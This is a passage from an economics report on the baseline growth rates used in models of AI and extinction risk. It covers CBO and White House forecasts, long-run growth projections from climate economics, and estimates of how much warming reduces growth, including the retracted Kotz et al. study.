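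### Where the productivity number comes from

Results for rich countries are similar, but the growth assumed for the leading economy varies more. The table compares three assumptions from the survey, converted to output per worker by assuming that capital keeps pace. The cutoffs use the same settings as before and treat each rate as permanent growth in consumption per person.

| Projection | Assumption for the leading economy | Long-run growth of output per worker | Extinction-risk cutoff |
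|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2017 | Total factor productivity grows 1.5 percent a year | about 2.25 percent | 4.4 percent |
| Australian Treasury, 2013 | Output per worker grows 1.7 percent a year | 1.7 percent | 5.5 percent |
| OECD, 2023 | Labour efficiency grows 1 percent a year | 1.0 percent | 7.3 percent |

The dates matter because the OECD's economists chose their number later, after more years of weak productivity growth. Forecasters often build recent experience into their method. Goldman Sachs, for instance, raises or lowers a country's projected growth based on its growth over the past decade. That is sensible for the next ten years, but it means a modeller can learn more from a long-run projection about the recent past than about the second half of the century.

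CBO projects that productivity in businesses outside farming, which make up most of the economy, will grow by an average of 1.1 percent a year over the next three decades. Its projection of output per person lies between Philippon's exponential path, which grows by about 1.8 percent a year, and his additive path, which grows by an average of about 1.1 percent a year between 2026 and 2056.

### How accurate have official forecasts been?

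The White House published a comparison of forecasts made since 2002 with actual outcomes. The table gives the errors for average annual growth of total output, in percentage points. A positive average error means that forecasts were too high on average. The average size of the errors counts overestimates and underestimates alike.

| Forecaster | Average error, two years ahead | Average size of error, two years ahead | Average error, six years ahead | Average size of error, six years ahead |
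|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| CBO | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Blue Chip panel | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The published table labels the six-year growth errors as errors in consumer prices. This is evidently a mistake, since they appear under the growth heading and a separate set of six-year inflation errors follows.

All three were too optimistic, and more so over six years than over two. The White House's average six-year error equals the average size of its errors, so practically every one of its six-year forecasts must have been too high. CBO's average error of 0.9 percentage points a year would leave output about 5 percent below the forecast after six years.

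The White House says its forecasts are optimistic partly because each administration assumes Congress will pass its proposals. CBO makes no such assumption and still overestimated growth, so there must be other causes. Forecasters who extend a past trend will overshoot when productivity slows, as it did in these years. The period also includes the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, and it contains only about four non-overlapping six-year spans, so a few bad events can dominate the average.

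Subtracting the past error from today's forecasts would therefore be too mechanical. It would lower the White House figure from 3.0 percent to 1.7 percent, close to CBO's 1.8 percent, but it would also lower CBO's figure to 0.9 percent, or about 0.7 percent per person. Still, given this record, a modeller has little reason to round CBO's projection up to 2 percent per person.

CBO estimates roughly a two-thirds chance that output will grow by between 0.5 and 3.9 percent in 2026. It gives the same odds that output in current dollars will grow by an average of 2.7 to 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. The economy would be about a third larger in dollars at the top of that range than at the bottom, though some of the range reflects uncertainty about inflation.

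### How much AI do the projections already include?

In its summary of the February outlook, CBO (2026) says that productivity will grow faster as more people adopt generative AI. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites the full report as estimating that this will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth in businesses outside farming over the coming decade. CBO has not published a figure for later years.

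Using CBO's projection as the usual baseline doesn't involve double counting, because that baseline includes the gains from existing AI tools. But a modeller would count those gains twice by treating the projection as a path with no AI at all and then adding an estimate of everything AI contributes, including ordinary tools. Dynan and her co-authors avoid this by defining their AI scenarios as additions to CBO's projection. If the policy in question would also stop people from adopting today's tools, the modeller should subtract the 0.1 points from the baseline.

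They estimate that an extra 0.5 points of productivity growth a year would raise total output by about 5 percent after ten years, 10 percent after twenty and 16 percent after thirty, once firms had invested more in response. An extra 0.1 points should raise output by about a fifth as much, as in the table below.

| Overstatement of output without AI | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
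|---|---|---|---|
| AI boost continues throughout | 1 percent | 2 percent | 3 percent |
| AI boost ends after ten years | 1 percent | about 1 percent | about 1 percent |

Removing a ten-year boost would raise Jones's cutoff from 5.9 to 6.0 percent, and removing a permanent one would raise it to 6.2 percent. Both changes are much smaller than the effect of using CBO's growth rate instead of the customary 2 percent.

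AI may also be in the baseline in ways that are harder to remove. Dynan and her co-authors point out that AI might add little to overall growth because other sources of productivity contribute less than they used to. AI could then be the next in a series of inventions that have kept American growth steady. If so, some of CBO's ordinary productivity trend would depend on AI, and subtracting 0.1 points would not remove all of AI's contribution. Spending on data centres also raises measured output, but a welfare model should count it only when it leads to more consumption.

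This problem may be much larger in the White House forecast. The White House attributes its 3 percent growth to policies such as deregulation, more energy production and new industry, and does not say how much comes from AI. *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, suggests that AI accounts for a significant part. In February, administration officials said that investment in factories and AI data centres could push first-quarter growth above 6 percent, according to Reuters' *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026).

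By 2036, total output would be about 13 percent larger on the White House path than on CBO's. If AI caused the whole difference, the White House path would overstate output without AI by more than ten times as much as CBO's path would. CBO's estimates don't rule out the White House forecast, whose path for output in current dollars grows by about 5.1 percent a year, at the upper edge of CBO's two-thirds range. But past White House forecasts have been much less accurate than this one would need to be.

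The White House does not forecast growth after 2036. If growth continued at 2.8 percent per person forever, the extinction-risk cutoff would be 3.7 percent. If it fell to 1.5 percent per person after 2036, the cutoff would be 5.0 percent, almost the same as for steady growth of 2 percent.

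## What growth do climate modellers assume to 2100 and beyond?

Climate economists need much longer projections than budget offices, because carbon dioxide emitted today will keep the planet warmer for centuries. They use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) explains that the estimate has to include damage two or three hundred years ahead. Growth affects how much people emit, how much warming can cost them, and how heavily economists discount the loss. Few other economists have projected growth so far ahead, so these projections are the closest thing to a ready-made baseline for a model of AI and extinction.

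### Five stories about the century

Most climate research uses the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five scenarios that researchers developed mainly for the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Each starts from a story about how the world develops. In SSP1 the world turns to sustainable development, and in SSP2 it carries on much as before. In SSP3 rival regions trade little and neglect education. SSP4 has deep inequality within and between countries, and SSP5 has rapid growth powered by fossil fuels.

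Economists then turn each story into income per person. *Updating the economic projections of the SSPs* (Dellink, Chateau and colleagues, 2024) describes the method used by a team at the OECD. The team starts with population and education projections from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). In the model, each country has its own technological frontier, which advances at a common rate adjusted for how heavily the country regulates its markets. Each year the country's productivity closes part of the gap to that frontier, and more of it if the country is open to trade. The model then adds workers, skills, capital, and income from oil and gas. These are staff projections, which the OECD does not endorse.

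*GDP Projections under the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann, 2024) describes a second team's model, estimated on data from 171 countries from 1970 to 2019. In this model, productivity depends on the age and education of the workforce as well as on the distance to the frontier.

In the original OECD version, world income per person grew by about 2 percent a year on average from 2010 to 2100 in SSP2. The average was about 1 percent in SSP3, 1.5 percent in SSP4, 2.5 percent in SSP1 and 3 percent in SSP5. New projections have since replaced these, but the scenarios' storylines have stayed the same. Riahi and van Vuuren's *New release of the socioeconomic projections of the SSPs (version 3.0)* announced an update that allowed for the pandemic and other recent events, and IIASA lists a further version from May 2025.

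Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann's updated growth rates are lower on average than their team's earlier ones in all five scenarios, and lower than the OECD's original ones. They now expect smaller gains in education and productivity, and slower catch-up by poor countries. Starting from the original average, their revision moves SSP2 growth below the customary 2 percent.

None of the five pathways has a probability attached, and their creators warned against treating them as if they did. A modeller who simply averaged them would be assuming that the extreme pathways are as likely as the middle one. The range may also be wrong. Buhaug and Vestby (2019), in *On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, object that the pathways assume poor countries will converge without major disruptions, which is not how those countries have grown in the past. Pielke, in *Take the Under*, quotes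 the economist Matthew Burgess and his colleagues, who want researchers to pay more attention to slow growth and slow convergence. The uneven record of catch-up since 1970 supports both criticisms.

The pathways also stop in 2100, so anyone who needs a longer horizon must extend them. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses a published extension to 2300 and acknowledges that probabilistic projections now exist.

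### Probabilities from a century of data

Müller, Stock and Watson (2022), in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, produced probabilities by fitting a statistical model to output per person in 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. The model splits each country's income into two parts:

ln(income of country i) = f + cᵢ,

where f is a frontier shared by all countries and cᵢ is the country's own position relative to it. For past years, f closely follows average income in the OECD.

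Shocks push the frontier's growth rate away from its long-run average, and it takes between 50 and 150 years to recover half the distance. Each country's position also drifts back towards a common average, but even more slowly. The working-paper version, *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019), gives a typical half-life of about 230 years for this drift, which corresponds to a catch-up speed of 0.3 percent a year. That is less than half the speed that Kremer, Willis and You found for recent decades.

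The model's median forecast is that the frontier will grow by 1.87 percent a year over the next hundred years, with a two-thirds chance of a rate between 0.92 and 2.72 percent. For the world as a whole, the median is 2.04 percent and the two-thirds range is 1.06 to 2.96 percent. People at the frontier a century from now could be anywhere from two and a half to fifteen times as rich as today, and there is a one in three chance that the outcome falls outside that range.

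The width of the range depends largely on how much the frontier's growth rate drifts over time, and 118 years of data provide very little information about this. Müller and his co-authors had to choose a plausible set of values for this drift, and the data barely changed it. When they halved those values, the range for the frontier narrowed to 1.34–2.64 percent. When they raised them by half, it widened to 0.53–2.88 percent and the median fell to 1.75 percent. They acknowledge that other economists might reasonably choose differently.

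They also tested the method by making forecasts as if from 1977, 1987 and 1997. The 1977 forecasts overestimated how countries would do relative to the frontier. About half the countries ended up in the bottom quarter of their predicted range, where only a quarter should have been. The later forecasts did better. Growth at the frontier was below the median forecast in all six tests, though never by a surprising amount. The test periods overlap so much that they amount to only one or two independent trials.

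### Adding expert judgement

Resources for the Future (RFF), a research institute in Washington, combined this model with economists' opinions. The National Academies of Sciences had recommended this approach in 2017, reasoning that historical data alone are unlikely to capture everything that could happen over several centuries.

Rennert and his co-authors interviewed ten specialists in growth and macroeconomics in 2019 and 2020, for about two hours each. The experts first answered eleven questions whose answers the interviewers already knew, giving a best guess and a 90 percent range for each. The researchers used these responses to check whether the experts' ranges were too narrow or too wide, and gave more weight to the experts who did well. Each expert then estimated output per person in the OECD in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, giving a median and the 1st, 5th, 95th and 99th percentiles.

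Most of the experts' medians implied slower growth than in the past hundred years. When the researchers combined the answers, the median was lower and the range narrower than in the statistical model for all four dates. The 1st and 99th percentiles for long-run growth were −0.6 and 4.4 percent a year. From 2020 to 2300, the first rate would reduce income per person to less than a fifth of its starting level, and the second would multiply it by about 170,000.

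The researchers dropped some extreme paths from the statistical model's 2,000 growth paths and changed the probabilities of the rest so that the set as a whole matched the experts' views. Those views have no weight in 2030, and their weight rises steadily to 100 percent in 2200. It is about 40 percent in 2100, so the projections for this century still depend more on past data than on the experts' views.

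*Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) reports that the resulting mean growth rate for the United States starts at 1.7 percent in 2021, is about 1.5 percent between 2030 and 2100, and declines further over the following century. The median for world output per person is only slightly above SSP3, the slowest of the five pathways. Resources for the Future (2022) has published 10,000 draws from the projections, so modellers can use the whole set instead of a single rate.

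One expert in the survey included events that would end civilisation, and the researchers dropped that expert's answers because they distorted the combined result and were outside the survey's scope. The projections therefore leave out most of the background risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner worry about, and anyone modelling extinction has to add it separately. The researchers also asked the experts to leave out further climate change, but several said they could not separate it from other things that might slow growth. Subtracting climate damage from the projections may therefore count some of it twice.

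### A survey and a falling productivity trend

In an earlier survey, published in 2018, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus asked economists for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of growth in six groups of countries. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) summarises the result as growth of about 2 percent a year to 2100, plus or minus 1 percentage point. Rennert and his co-authors report that the survey's range was wider than that of the SSPs.

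The survey and the statistical model give nearly the same growth rate for the world, and both are close to the past rate. O'Neill and colleagues calculate that world output per person grew by 2.07 percent a year from 1950 to 2024. The agreement between the survey and the model is less reassuring than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because the economists surveyed knew the same history that Müller and his co-authors fed into their model.

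William Nordhaus's own climate model, DICE, assumes a gradual slowdown. In the 2023 version, as in earlier ones, productivity growth falls by a small fraction of itself each year, so growth fades without ever reaching zero. RICE, his model with separate regions, works in a similar way. *Dynamics of Global Emission Permit Prices and Regional Social Cost of Carbon* (2023) follows RICE for the years after 2100, with American growth per person g given by

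g = 0.33 percent + (growth in 2099 − 0.33 percent) × e^(−0.01t),

where t is the number of years since 2099. If growth in 2099 were 1.5 percent, it would be about 0.8 percent a century later and 0.5 percent by 2300. Other regions catch up at 0.5 percent a year. The final rate of 0.33 percent happens to match what Jones's theory predicts when β is 3 and the research workforce grows by 1 percent a year, but here it is an assumption, and nothing in the equation depends on researchers or population.

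### What the US government has used

From 2010, a group of US federal agencies estimated the social cost of carbon from five scenarios developed in an earlier modelling exercise. It treated the scenarios as equally likely and extended them to 2300 by assuming that growth in output and population would fall linearly to zero. If income per person were growing by 2 percent in 2100, it would then rise about sevenfold over the next two centuries, compared with 55-fold if growth stayed at 2 percent. The National Academies criticised the group for giving no reason for either the equal weights or the decline to zero growth, which was only a convenient way to finish the calculation.

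The Biden administration kept those scenarios for its interim value of $51 a tonne in 2021. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency switched to the RFF projections, and its new central estimate was about $190, though better damage estimates and a lower discount rate also contributed to the increase. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group by executive order and withdrew its estimates. That May, the White House budget office told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law requires it. That left the government without an official growth path to 2300.

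### How close are these paths to 2 percent?

The next table compares the central paths with constant growth. The last two columns are new calculations that treat each rate as permanent, and the cutoffs use the same settings as before.

| Path | Growth per person to 2100 | After 2100 | Income in 75 years (today = 1) | Extinction-risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent | 4.5 | 4.9 percent |
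| Müller and colleagues, frontier, median | 1.9 percent | Similar, to 2117 | 4.1 | 5.1 percent |
| Müller and colleagues, world, median | 2.0 percent | Similar, to 2117 | 4.6 | 4.8 percent |
| Christensen survey, world | About 2 percent | Not covered | 4.5 | 4.9 percent |
| SSP2, world, original version | About 2 percent | Not covered | 4.5 | 4.9 percent |
| RFF, United States, mean | 1.5 percent | Declining | 3.1 | 5.9 percent |

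Three of the paths near 2 percent are for the whole world and include catch-up by poor countries, so they don't support 2 percent growth at the frontier. Müller and his co-authors do support frontier growth close to 2 percent. The RFF figure for the United States is lower and agrees with the 1.5 percent implied by CBO's projection, although the methods are very different.

If American growth faded after 2100 as it does in the RICE equation, the cutoff in the last row would rise only from 5.9 to 6.0 percent. At a discount rate of 0.2 percent, it would rise from 1.4 to 1.7 percent.

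The uncertainty around each central path matters more than the differences between the paths. The cutoffs are 7.6 and 3.8 percent at the two ends of Müller's two-thirds range for the frontier.

### Do the fast paths already include AI?

The RFF experts most often named rapid technological progress as the reason growth might be high, and some of them may have been thinking of AI. But they answered at least two years before ChatGPT was released, and their 99th percentile of 4.4 percent is less than half the growth rate that Jones assumes with AI. Rennert and his co-authors also removed paths on which growth averaged more than about 5 percent a year to 2300, because no country has ever sustained that rate for so long.

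These projections therefore do not include explosive growth, partly by design. They probably do include a milder AI boom, with growth of 3 or 4 percent for several decades, but no one can separate it from the other reasons for fast growth. The resulting error is small if utility has a ceiling, as in the earlier example of a one in ten chance of infinite income, but would be larger if utility were logarithmic.

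### Do the slow paths reflect falling populations?

Climate modellers mostly don't account for the effect of population size on growth in income per person. The RFF population projections include steep declines, with a median of 7.5 billion people in 2300 and a 90 percent range from 2.8 to 20.5 billion. But the researchers drew population and income per person independently, so a world that shrinks to 3 billion people is as likely to have fast growth as one that expands to 20 billion. In semi-endogenous growth theory, the larger population would usually end up with higher income per person.

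The experts might have allowed for this in their low estimates. However, the cause they mentioned most often was climate change, followed by war, natural catastrophes and global health crises. A shortage of researchers was not among the leading answers.

In the SSPs, SSP1 and SSP5 have the smallest populations and the fastest economic growth, while SSP3 has the largest population and the slowest growth. This makes sense over a few decades, because better education tends to reduce births and raise incomes. Over several centuries, the tendency of larger populations to produce more ideas could matter more, but the OECD and IIASA models have no term for the number of people doing research.

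### Could a long historical record reveal stagnation?

Output per person in the OECD grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1901 to 1930, 2.0 percent from 1931 to 1960, 2.9 percent from 1961 to 1990 and 1.4 percent from 1991 to 2017. Müller and his co-authors model the recent slowdown as one more departure from a long-run average of about 1.9 percent, and expect growth to drift back to that average.

That is a reasonable reading of the numbers if nothing else is known. But the average partly reflects longer schooling and a rising share of workers in research. These trends can't continue indefinitely, and the model doesn't include them. It also has no data from a rich world with a shrinking population, because there has never been one. More decades of the same kind of data would not solve this problem.

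The statistical model allows for slow growth but doesn't explain it. Interpolating between its published percentiles gives roughly a one in five chance that the frontier will grow by less than 1 percent a year over the next century. Someone who finds the evidence on research productivity and population convincing should put that chance considerably higher. The RFF experts also leaned towards slower growth, choosing medians below the historical average, so their projections are a better starting point than the statistical model alone.

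## How much would climate change reduce growth?

What a modeller should subtract for climate damage depends mainly on whether heat lowers the level of output or its growth rate. If a hotter climate had only a level effect and made every economy 3 percent less productive, people would be 3 percent poorer in 2100 and still only 3 percent poorer in 2200. A growth effect compounds, so that after a number of years

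loss = 1 − e^(−reduction in growth × years).

If warming lowers annual growth by 0.1 percentage points for 75 years, final income is about 7 percent lower than it would be without further warming. If it lowers growth by 0.5 points, final income is about 31 percent lower. With a 2 percent baseline, people would still be about three times as rich as they are now, even after the 31 percent loss.

### What a hot year can reveal

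Nobody can observe the same economy with and without a century of warming, so economists look at what happens when a country has an unusually hot year. A typical study covers many countries over several decades and estimates an equation such as

growth = country effect + year effect + a × (temperature this year) + b × (temperature last year).

The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as India being both hotter and poorer than Norway. The year effect accounts for anything that affects all countries at once, such as an oil crisis.

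Suppose a hot year cuts output by 1 percent. If this is a level effect, output recovers when the temperature does. Growth is about 1 percentage point lower in the hot year and 1 point higher in the next, so the two changes add up to zero. If it is a growth effect, output doesn't rebound and the sum stays negative. The rebound from a level effect may take many years, and economists then have to add up many small, uncertain coefficients. Hot years also tend to follow one another, which delays the rebound and can make a level effect look permanent.

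Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2012), in *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth*, applied this method to about 125 countries from 1950 to 2003. A year that was 1°C warmer lowered growth in poor countries by about 1.3 percentage points. They found no clear effect in rich countries. They saw little sign of a rebound and concluded that heat may reduce the growth rate as well as the level of output.

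Their estimate implies a much larger loss if warming lowers the growth rate of output rather than its level. If a poor country warms steadily by 1.4°C over 75 years and the effect is on the level of output, its income ends up about 2 percent lower. If each degree lowers annual growth by 1.3 percentage points for as long as the heat lasts, growth is 0.9 points lower on average and income ends up about half what it would have been.

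*Global Non-linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2015) examines how the effect of temperature depends on how warm a country already is. In data from 166 countries between 1960 and 2010, economies did best at an average temperature of about 13°C, so warming would help some cold countries and hurt hot ones. Burke and his co-authors assumed that the growth effects last, and projected that unmitigated warming would leave average world income in 2100 about 23 percent lower than it would be without warming.

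The 23 percent figure is for a high-emissions scenario called RCP8.5, with roughly 4°C of warming over this century. *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke 2026) reports that the project that coordinates the world's climate models has retired this scenario and its successor as implausible. The new middle scenario has about a third as much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. A model that assumes less warming would need a smaller figure.

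*The GDP-Temperature Relationship* (Newell, Prest and Sexton, 2021) examined how much such results depend on the choice of equation by estimating 800 versions and testing how well each predicted data not used to estimate it. Many versions did about equally well, including some with no temperature effect at all. Among the best performers with growth effects, the 95 percent range for income in 2100 ran from an 84 percent loss to a 359 percent gain, equivalent to changing annual growth by between roughly −2 and +2 percentage points. Versions with level effects gave losses of about 1 to 3 percent. Adding temperatures from earlier years gave results that pointed towards level effects.

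### Persistent but not permanent

Nath, Ramey and Klenow (2025), in *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?*, argue for something in between. If heat permanently lowered a country's growth rate, the income gap between hot and cold countries would grow without limit. They present evidence that this doesn't happen, because technology flows between countries and ties their growth rates together. They also trace the effect of a temperature shock over the following years and find that it is large and long-lasting, partly because the higher temperature itself lasts.

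Their estimates imply that unabated warming would reduce world output by 8 to 13 percent. That is at least three to six times the loss if warming affected only the level of output, and 25 to 70 percent less than the loss if it permanently affected the growth rate.

The argument from technology flows shows only that one country can't keep falling further behind the others forever. Heat could still slow growth worldwide by slowing research at the frontier. But in semi-endogenous theory, even a lasting cut in research productivity lowers only the level of output, not its long-run growth rate, which depends on how fast the research workforce grows. Both arguments suggest that permanent growth effects are unlikely, and they are stronger evidence than the yearly data, which can't show whether the effects on growth are permanent.

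### Shocks to global temperature

Studies that compare countries miss the effects of global warming that all countries share, because their year effects remove them. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, therefore use the average temperature of the whole planet, including the oceans. They measure how far it departs from its recent trend over two years, then follow world output per person for the next ten years.

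Using data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, Bilal and Känzig estimate that a 1°C shock to global temperature lowers world output per person by 14 percent after six years, with a 95 percent range of 6 to 22 percent. In a smaller set of 43 countries with data going back to 1860, the fall is 18 percent after five years. The temperature shock fades to about half a degree, so a permanent rise of 1°C would do more damage, and they estimate that it would lower output per person by 22 to 34 percent. When they apply the same method to each country's own temperature, the estimated loss from a permanent 1°C rise is about 3 percent, which is in line with most earlier work and not statistically significant.

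They attribute the gap to extreme weather. Droughts, storms and heavy rain depend on ocean temperatures and moisture around the globe, so their frequency rises after a global shock but hardly at all after a local one. The four kinds of extreme event they measure account for about half of the estimated effect.

They then use the estimates in a growth model that assumes level effects. If the world warms to 3°C above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100, which they count as 2°C of warming from 2024, output per person ends up 53 percent lower than it would without that warming. The 95 percent range is 29 to 77 percent.

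The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published Bilal and Känzig's paper in 2026, as Owen and Schneider note in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*, so the paper deserves serious weight. Its obvious weakness is that the main sample has only 60 yearly observations, because the planet has only one average temperature. The typical shock was 0.13°C and the largest 0.30°C, and the projection extrapolates from these to 2°C. With so few observations, a handful of recessions that happened to follow warm years could greatly affect the estimates. Bilal and Känzig get similar results when they control for recessions, oil prices and interest rates, leave out El Niño and volcanic eruptions, or use shorter periods, but they concede that no set of such checks is exhaustive.

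The estimated loss in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* has also risen, from 12 percent per degree in an earlier abstract to over 20 percent in the January 2026 revision. Much of the increase seems to come from converting a fading shock into a permanent one.

A more basic reason to doubt the estimates is that they imply world output per person would be more than 20 percent higher today if the planet had not warmed since 1960. Bilal and Känzig reply that ordinary fluctuations hid the loss because it built up in small steps. They may be right, but the OECD puts today's loss at under 2 percent. When estimates of past damage differ tenfold, it is hard to be confident about projections for 2100.

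### The study that *Nature* retracted

*The economic commitment of climate change*, published in *Nature* in April 2024 by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, projected that climate change would cut world income by 19 percent by 2049. The projection was based on about 40 years of weather and income data from more than 1,600 regions. The loss was six times the cost of meeting the Paris climate targets, according to Scimex's *Climate change is set to drop the world's income by 19%*. The researchers thought past emissions had already made most of the loss unavoidable.

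The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, quickly adopted the result. It writes climate scenarios that banks use to test their finances. For its fifth set, in November 2024, it replaced an older damage curve by Kalkuhl and Wenz with the new one, and NGFS (2024) acknowledged that estimated losses had risen significantly. Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions* puts the losses at 15 percent of world output by 2050 with 2°C of warming and 30 percent by 2100 with 3°C, about three times the earlier figures.

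Critics then found two problems. Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, who co-wrote the 2015 study, showed that the result depended heavily on Uzbekistan, where the economic data were wrong. Without it, the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62 to 23 percent. A false jump in income that happens to follow unusual weather looks like a climate effect, and the projection then applies that effect to every region on earth.

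Christof Schötz raised the other problem, that neighbouring regions share weather and economic shocks. The 1,600 regions therefore provide much less information than 1,600 independent regions would, and the published range was too narrow.

Kotz and his co-authors posted a revised analysis in August 2025, according to PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025). Their central estimate of the loss by mid-century fell only from 19 to 17 percent, but the range widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. The small change in the central estimate doesn't mean that the error was harmless, because they changed the method as well as the data. *Nature* decided that the changes were too extensive for a correction, and the team retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). Kotz and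 his colleagues told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the criticisms. They planned to submit a new version for peer review.

The NGFS at first said on the scenarios' web page that the revision had "limited impacts on results". After the retraction, it left the scenarios in use with a warning. It also promised a new method for the next set, due at the end of 2026, and set up an independent scientific committee (NGFS 2025). As of 23 October 2026, the recent entries in the NGFS publication list included no replacement.

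The retraction affects only some of the estimates in the NGFS scenarios. Estimates of the cost of moving to clean energy don't use the retracted paper's damage curve, unless they come from model runs that combine that cost with climate damage. But any NGFS path for output that includes damage from gradual warming still depends on the paper, so modellers shouldn't use such a path as a baseline.

### The OECD's damage curve

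The OECD added climate damage to its long-run scenarios in 2025. A global curve links warming to lost output, with a separate sensitivity for each of 139 countries. In the main scenario, where energy use keeps getting cleaner at its recent pace, warming reaches 2.5°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100. The loss rises from about 1.75 percent of world output today to nearly 9 percent (Guillemette, *New OECD long-run scenarios focus on the trade-off between carbon mitigation*). With a curve from the high end of recent research, the loss reaches 36 percent.

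A modeller who assumes less warming should also subtract the cost of achieving it. With the middle curve and clean-energy costs that fall slowly, a faster energy transition still leaves output lower in 2100 than carrying on as before. If those costs fall quickly, the transition pays for itself around 2085. With the high curve, it pays for itself in the 2040s or 2050s.

### From losses to growth rates

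To convert a loss by 2100 into an average yearly reduction in growth, a modeller can turn the earlier formula around:

reduction = −ln(1 − loss)/75.

Even a level effect looks just like slower growth while the temperature is rising steadily, because it takes away a little more output each year. When warming stops, growth recovers if the damage is a level effect and stays low if it is a growth effect.

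The conversion also requires a projection of future warming. If current policies continue, the world could be 2.8°C warmer than in pre-industrial times by 2100, according to the United Nations report described in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action, UN chief warns*, about 1.4°C of that warming has already happened, which leaves about another 1.4°C by 2100.

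The table scales the estimates proportionally to that path, except for the OECD's, which remain at 2.5°C of warming. These conversions are new calculations. The last column gives Jones's extinction-risk cutoff under the usual settings, with a baseline growth rate of 2 percent that falls by the stated amount for 75 years and then recovers. Without climate damage, the cutoff is 4.9 percent.

| Estimate | Further loss of income by 2100 | Yearly reduction in growth | Cutoff |
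|---|---|---|---|
| Level effects, 1–3 percent per degree | 1–4 percent | 0.02–0.06 points | 4.9–5.0 percent |
| Nath and colleagues, 2–3 percent per degree | 3–4 percent | 0.04–0.06 points | 4.9–5.0 percent |
| Burke and colleagues | 8 percent | 0.11 points | 5.1 percent |
| OECD, middle curve | 7 percent | 0.10 points | 5.1 percent |
| OECD, high curve | 35 percent | 0.6 points | 6.0 percent |
| Bilal and Känzig | 37 percent | 0.6 points | 6.1 percent |

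The figure of 2 to 3 percent per degree comes from Bilal and Känzig's summary of the results of Nath and colleagues. Without scaling, the published losses of 8 to 13 percent would reduce growth by 0.11 to 0.19 percentage points a year. The statistical range for the bottom row is 0.3 to 1.0 points. The revised but unpublished figure from Kotz and his co-authors would mean a reduction of about 0.6 points a year up to 2050. The table omits the estimate from Dell and her co-authors because they find an effect only in poor countries, where it is 0.9 points if it lasts and 0.02 points if it doesn't.

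Warming would also damage the economy in a future with transformative AI. Subtracting the same amount from AI growth of 10 percent lowers the cutoff in the bottom row only from 6.1 to 6.0 percent.

None of these estimates covers everything. The NGFS says its curve omits, among other things, rising seas and tipping points such as the collapse of an ice sheet. According to a summary of *Recalibrating climate risk*, estimates of the damage at 3°C differ by a factor of fourteen, and more data alone won't resolve the disagreement. The report suggests giving users a range of 44 to 88 percent. This range draws on expert judgement about extremes and collapse as well as on measured effects, so it suits a stress test better than a central baseline.

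### Who would lose most, and could they adapt?

Nearly every study finds larger losses in hot and poor countries. Dell and her co-authors found a clear effect only in poor ones. The retracted paper projected losses 60 percent greater in the countries least responsible for climate change than in richer ones, and the general pattern holds in the revised analysis. Bilal and Känzig find the same pattern, though their estimates of it are noisier, and they also find losses in cold and rich countries.

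A world average therefore understates the effect on the people who have the most to gain from growth. If warming took half a point off 2 percent growth for 75 years, the cutoff for someone who consumes half as much as an American would rise from 10.0 to 12.0 percent. The same loss of growth would raise an American's cutoff from 4.9 to 5.8 percent. A permanent growth effect as large as Dell's would also cancel more than half of the extra growth that a country at a tenth of frontier income gets from slow catch-up.

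Adaptation could make the losses smaller. People can move, breed new crops or rebuild a city over several decades, but not in response to one hot year, so estimates from yearly shocks mostly miss these changes. They also miss the fact that some ways of coping, such as pumping groundwater through a drought, work for a year and then run out. Bilal and Känzig find similar effects in early and late periods and infer that adaptation has not helped much so far. Faster adaptation in future would make their figures an upper bound, though it would have its own costs.

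### Does the baseline already include the damage?

The growth paths in earlier sections differ in how much climate damage they include. The OECD's 2025 scenarios already include it. In them, world output per person grows about 1.25 percent a year after 2050, and would grow roughly 1.35 percent without the middle curve's further losses. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways leave damage out by design, so a modeller should subtract it. The RFF projections include some damage, because not all the experts could set climate change aside.

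Past growth rates already reflect the damage done by past warming, so extrapolating them includes some of the effect of climate change. On the OECD's middle curve, this damage is too small to matter. But if Bilal and Känzig are right, warming has lowered world growth by an average of about 0.3 percentage points a year since 1960, and by 2019 growth was a third lower than it would have been without warming. In that case, someone who extrapolates the average since 1960 should subtract only another 0.3 points, instead of 0.6, and someone who extrapolates the past few years may not need to subtract anything.

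### Climate compared with a slowdown in ideas

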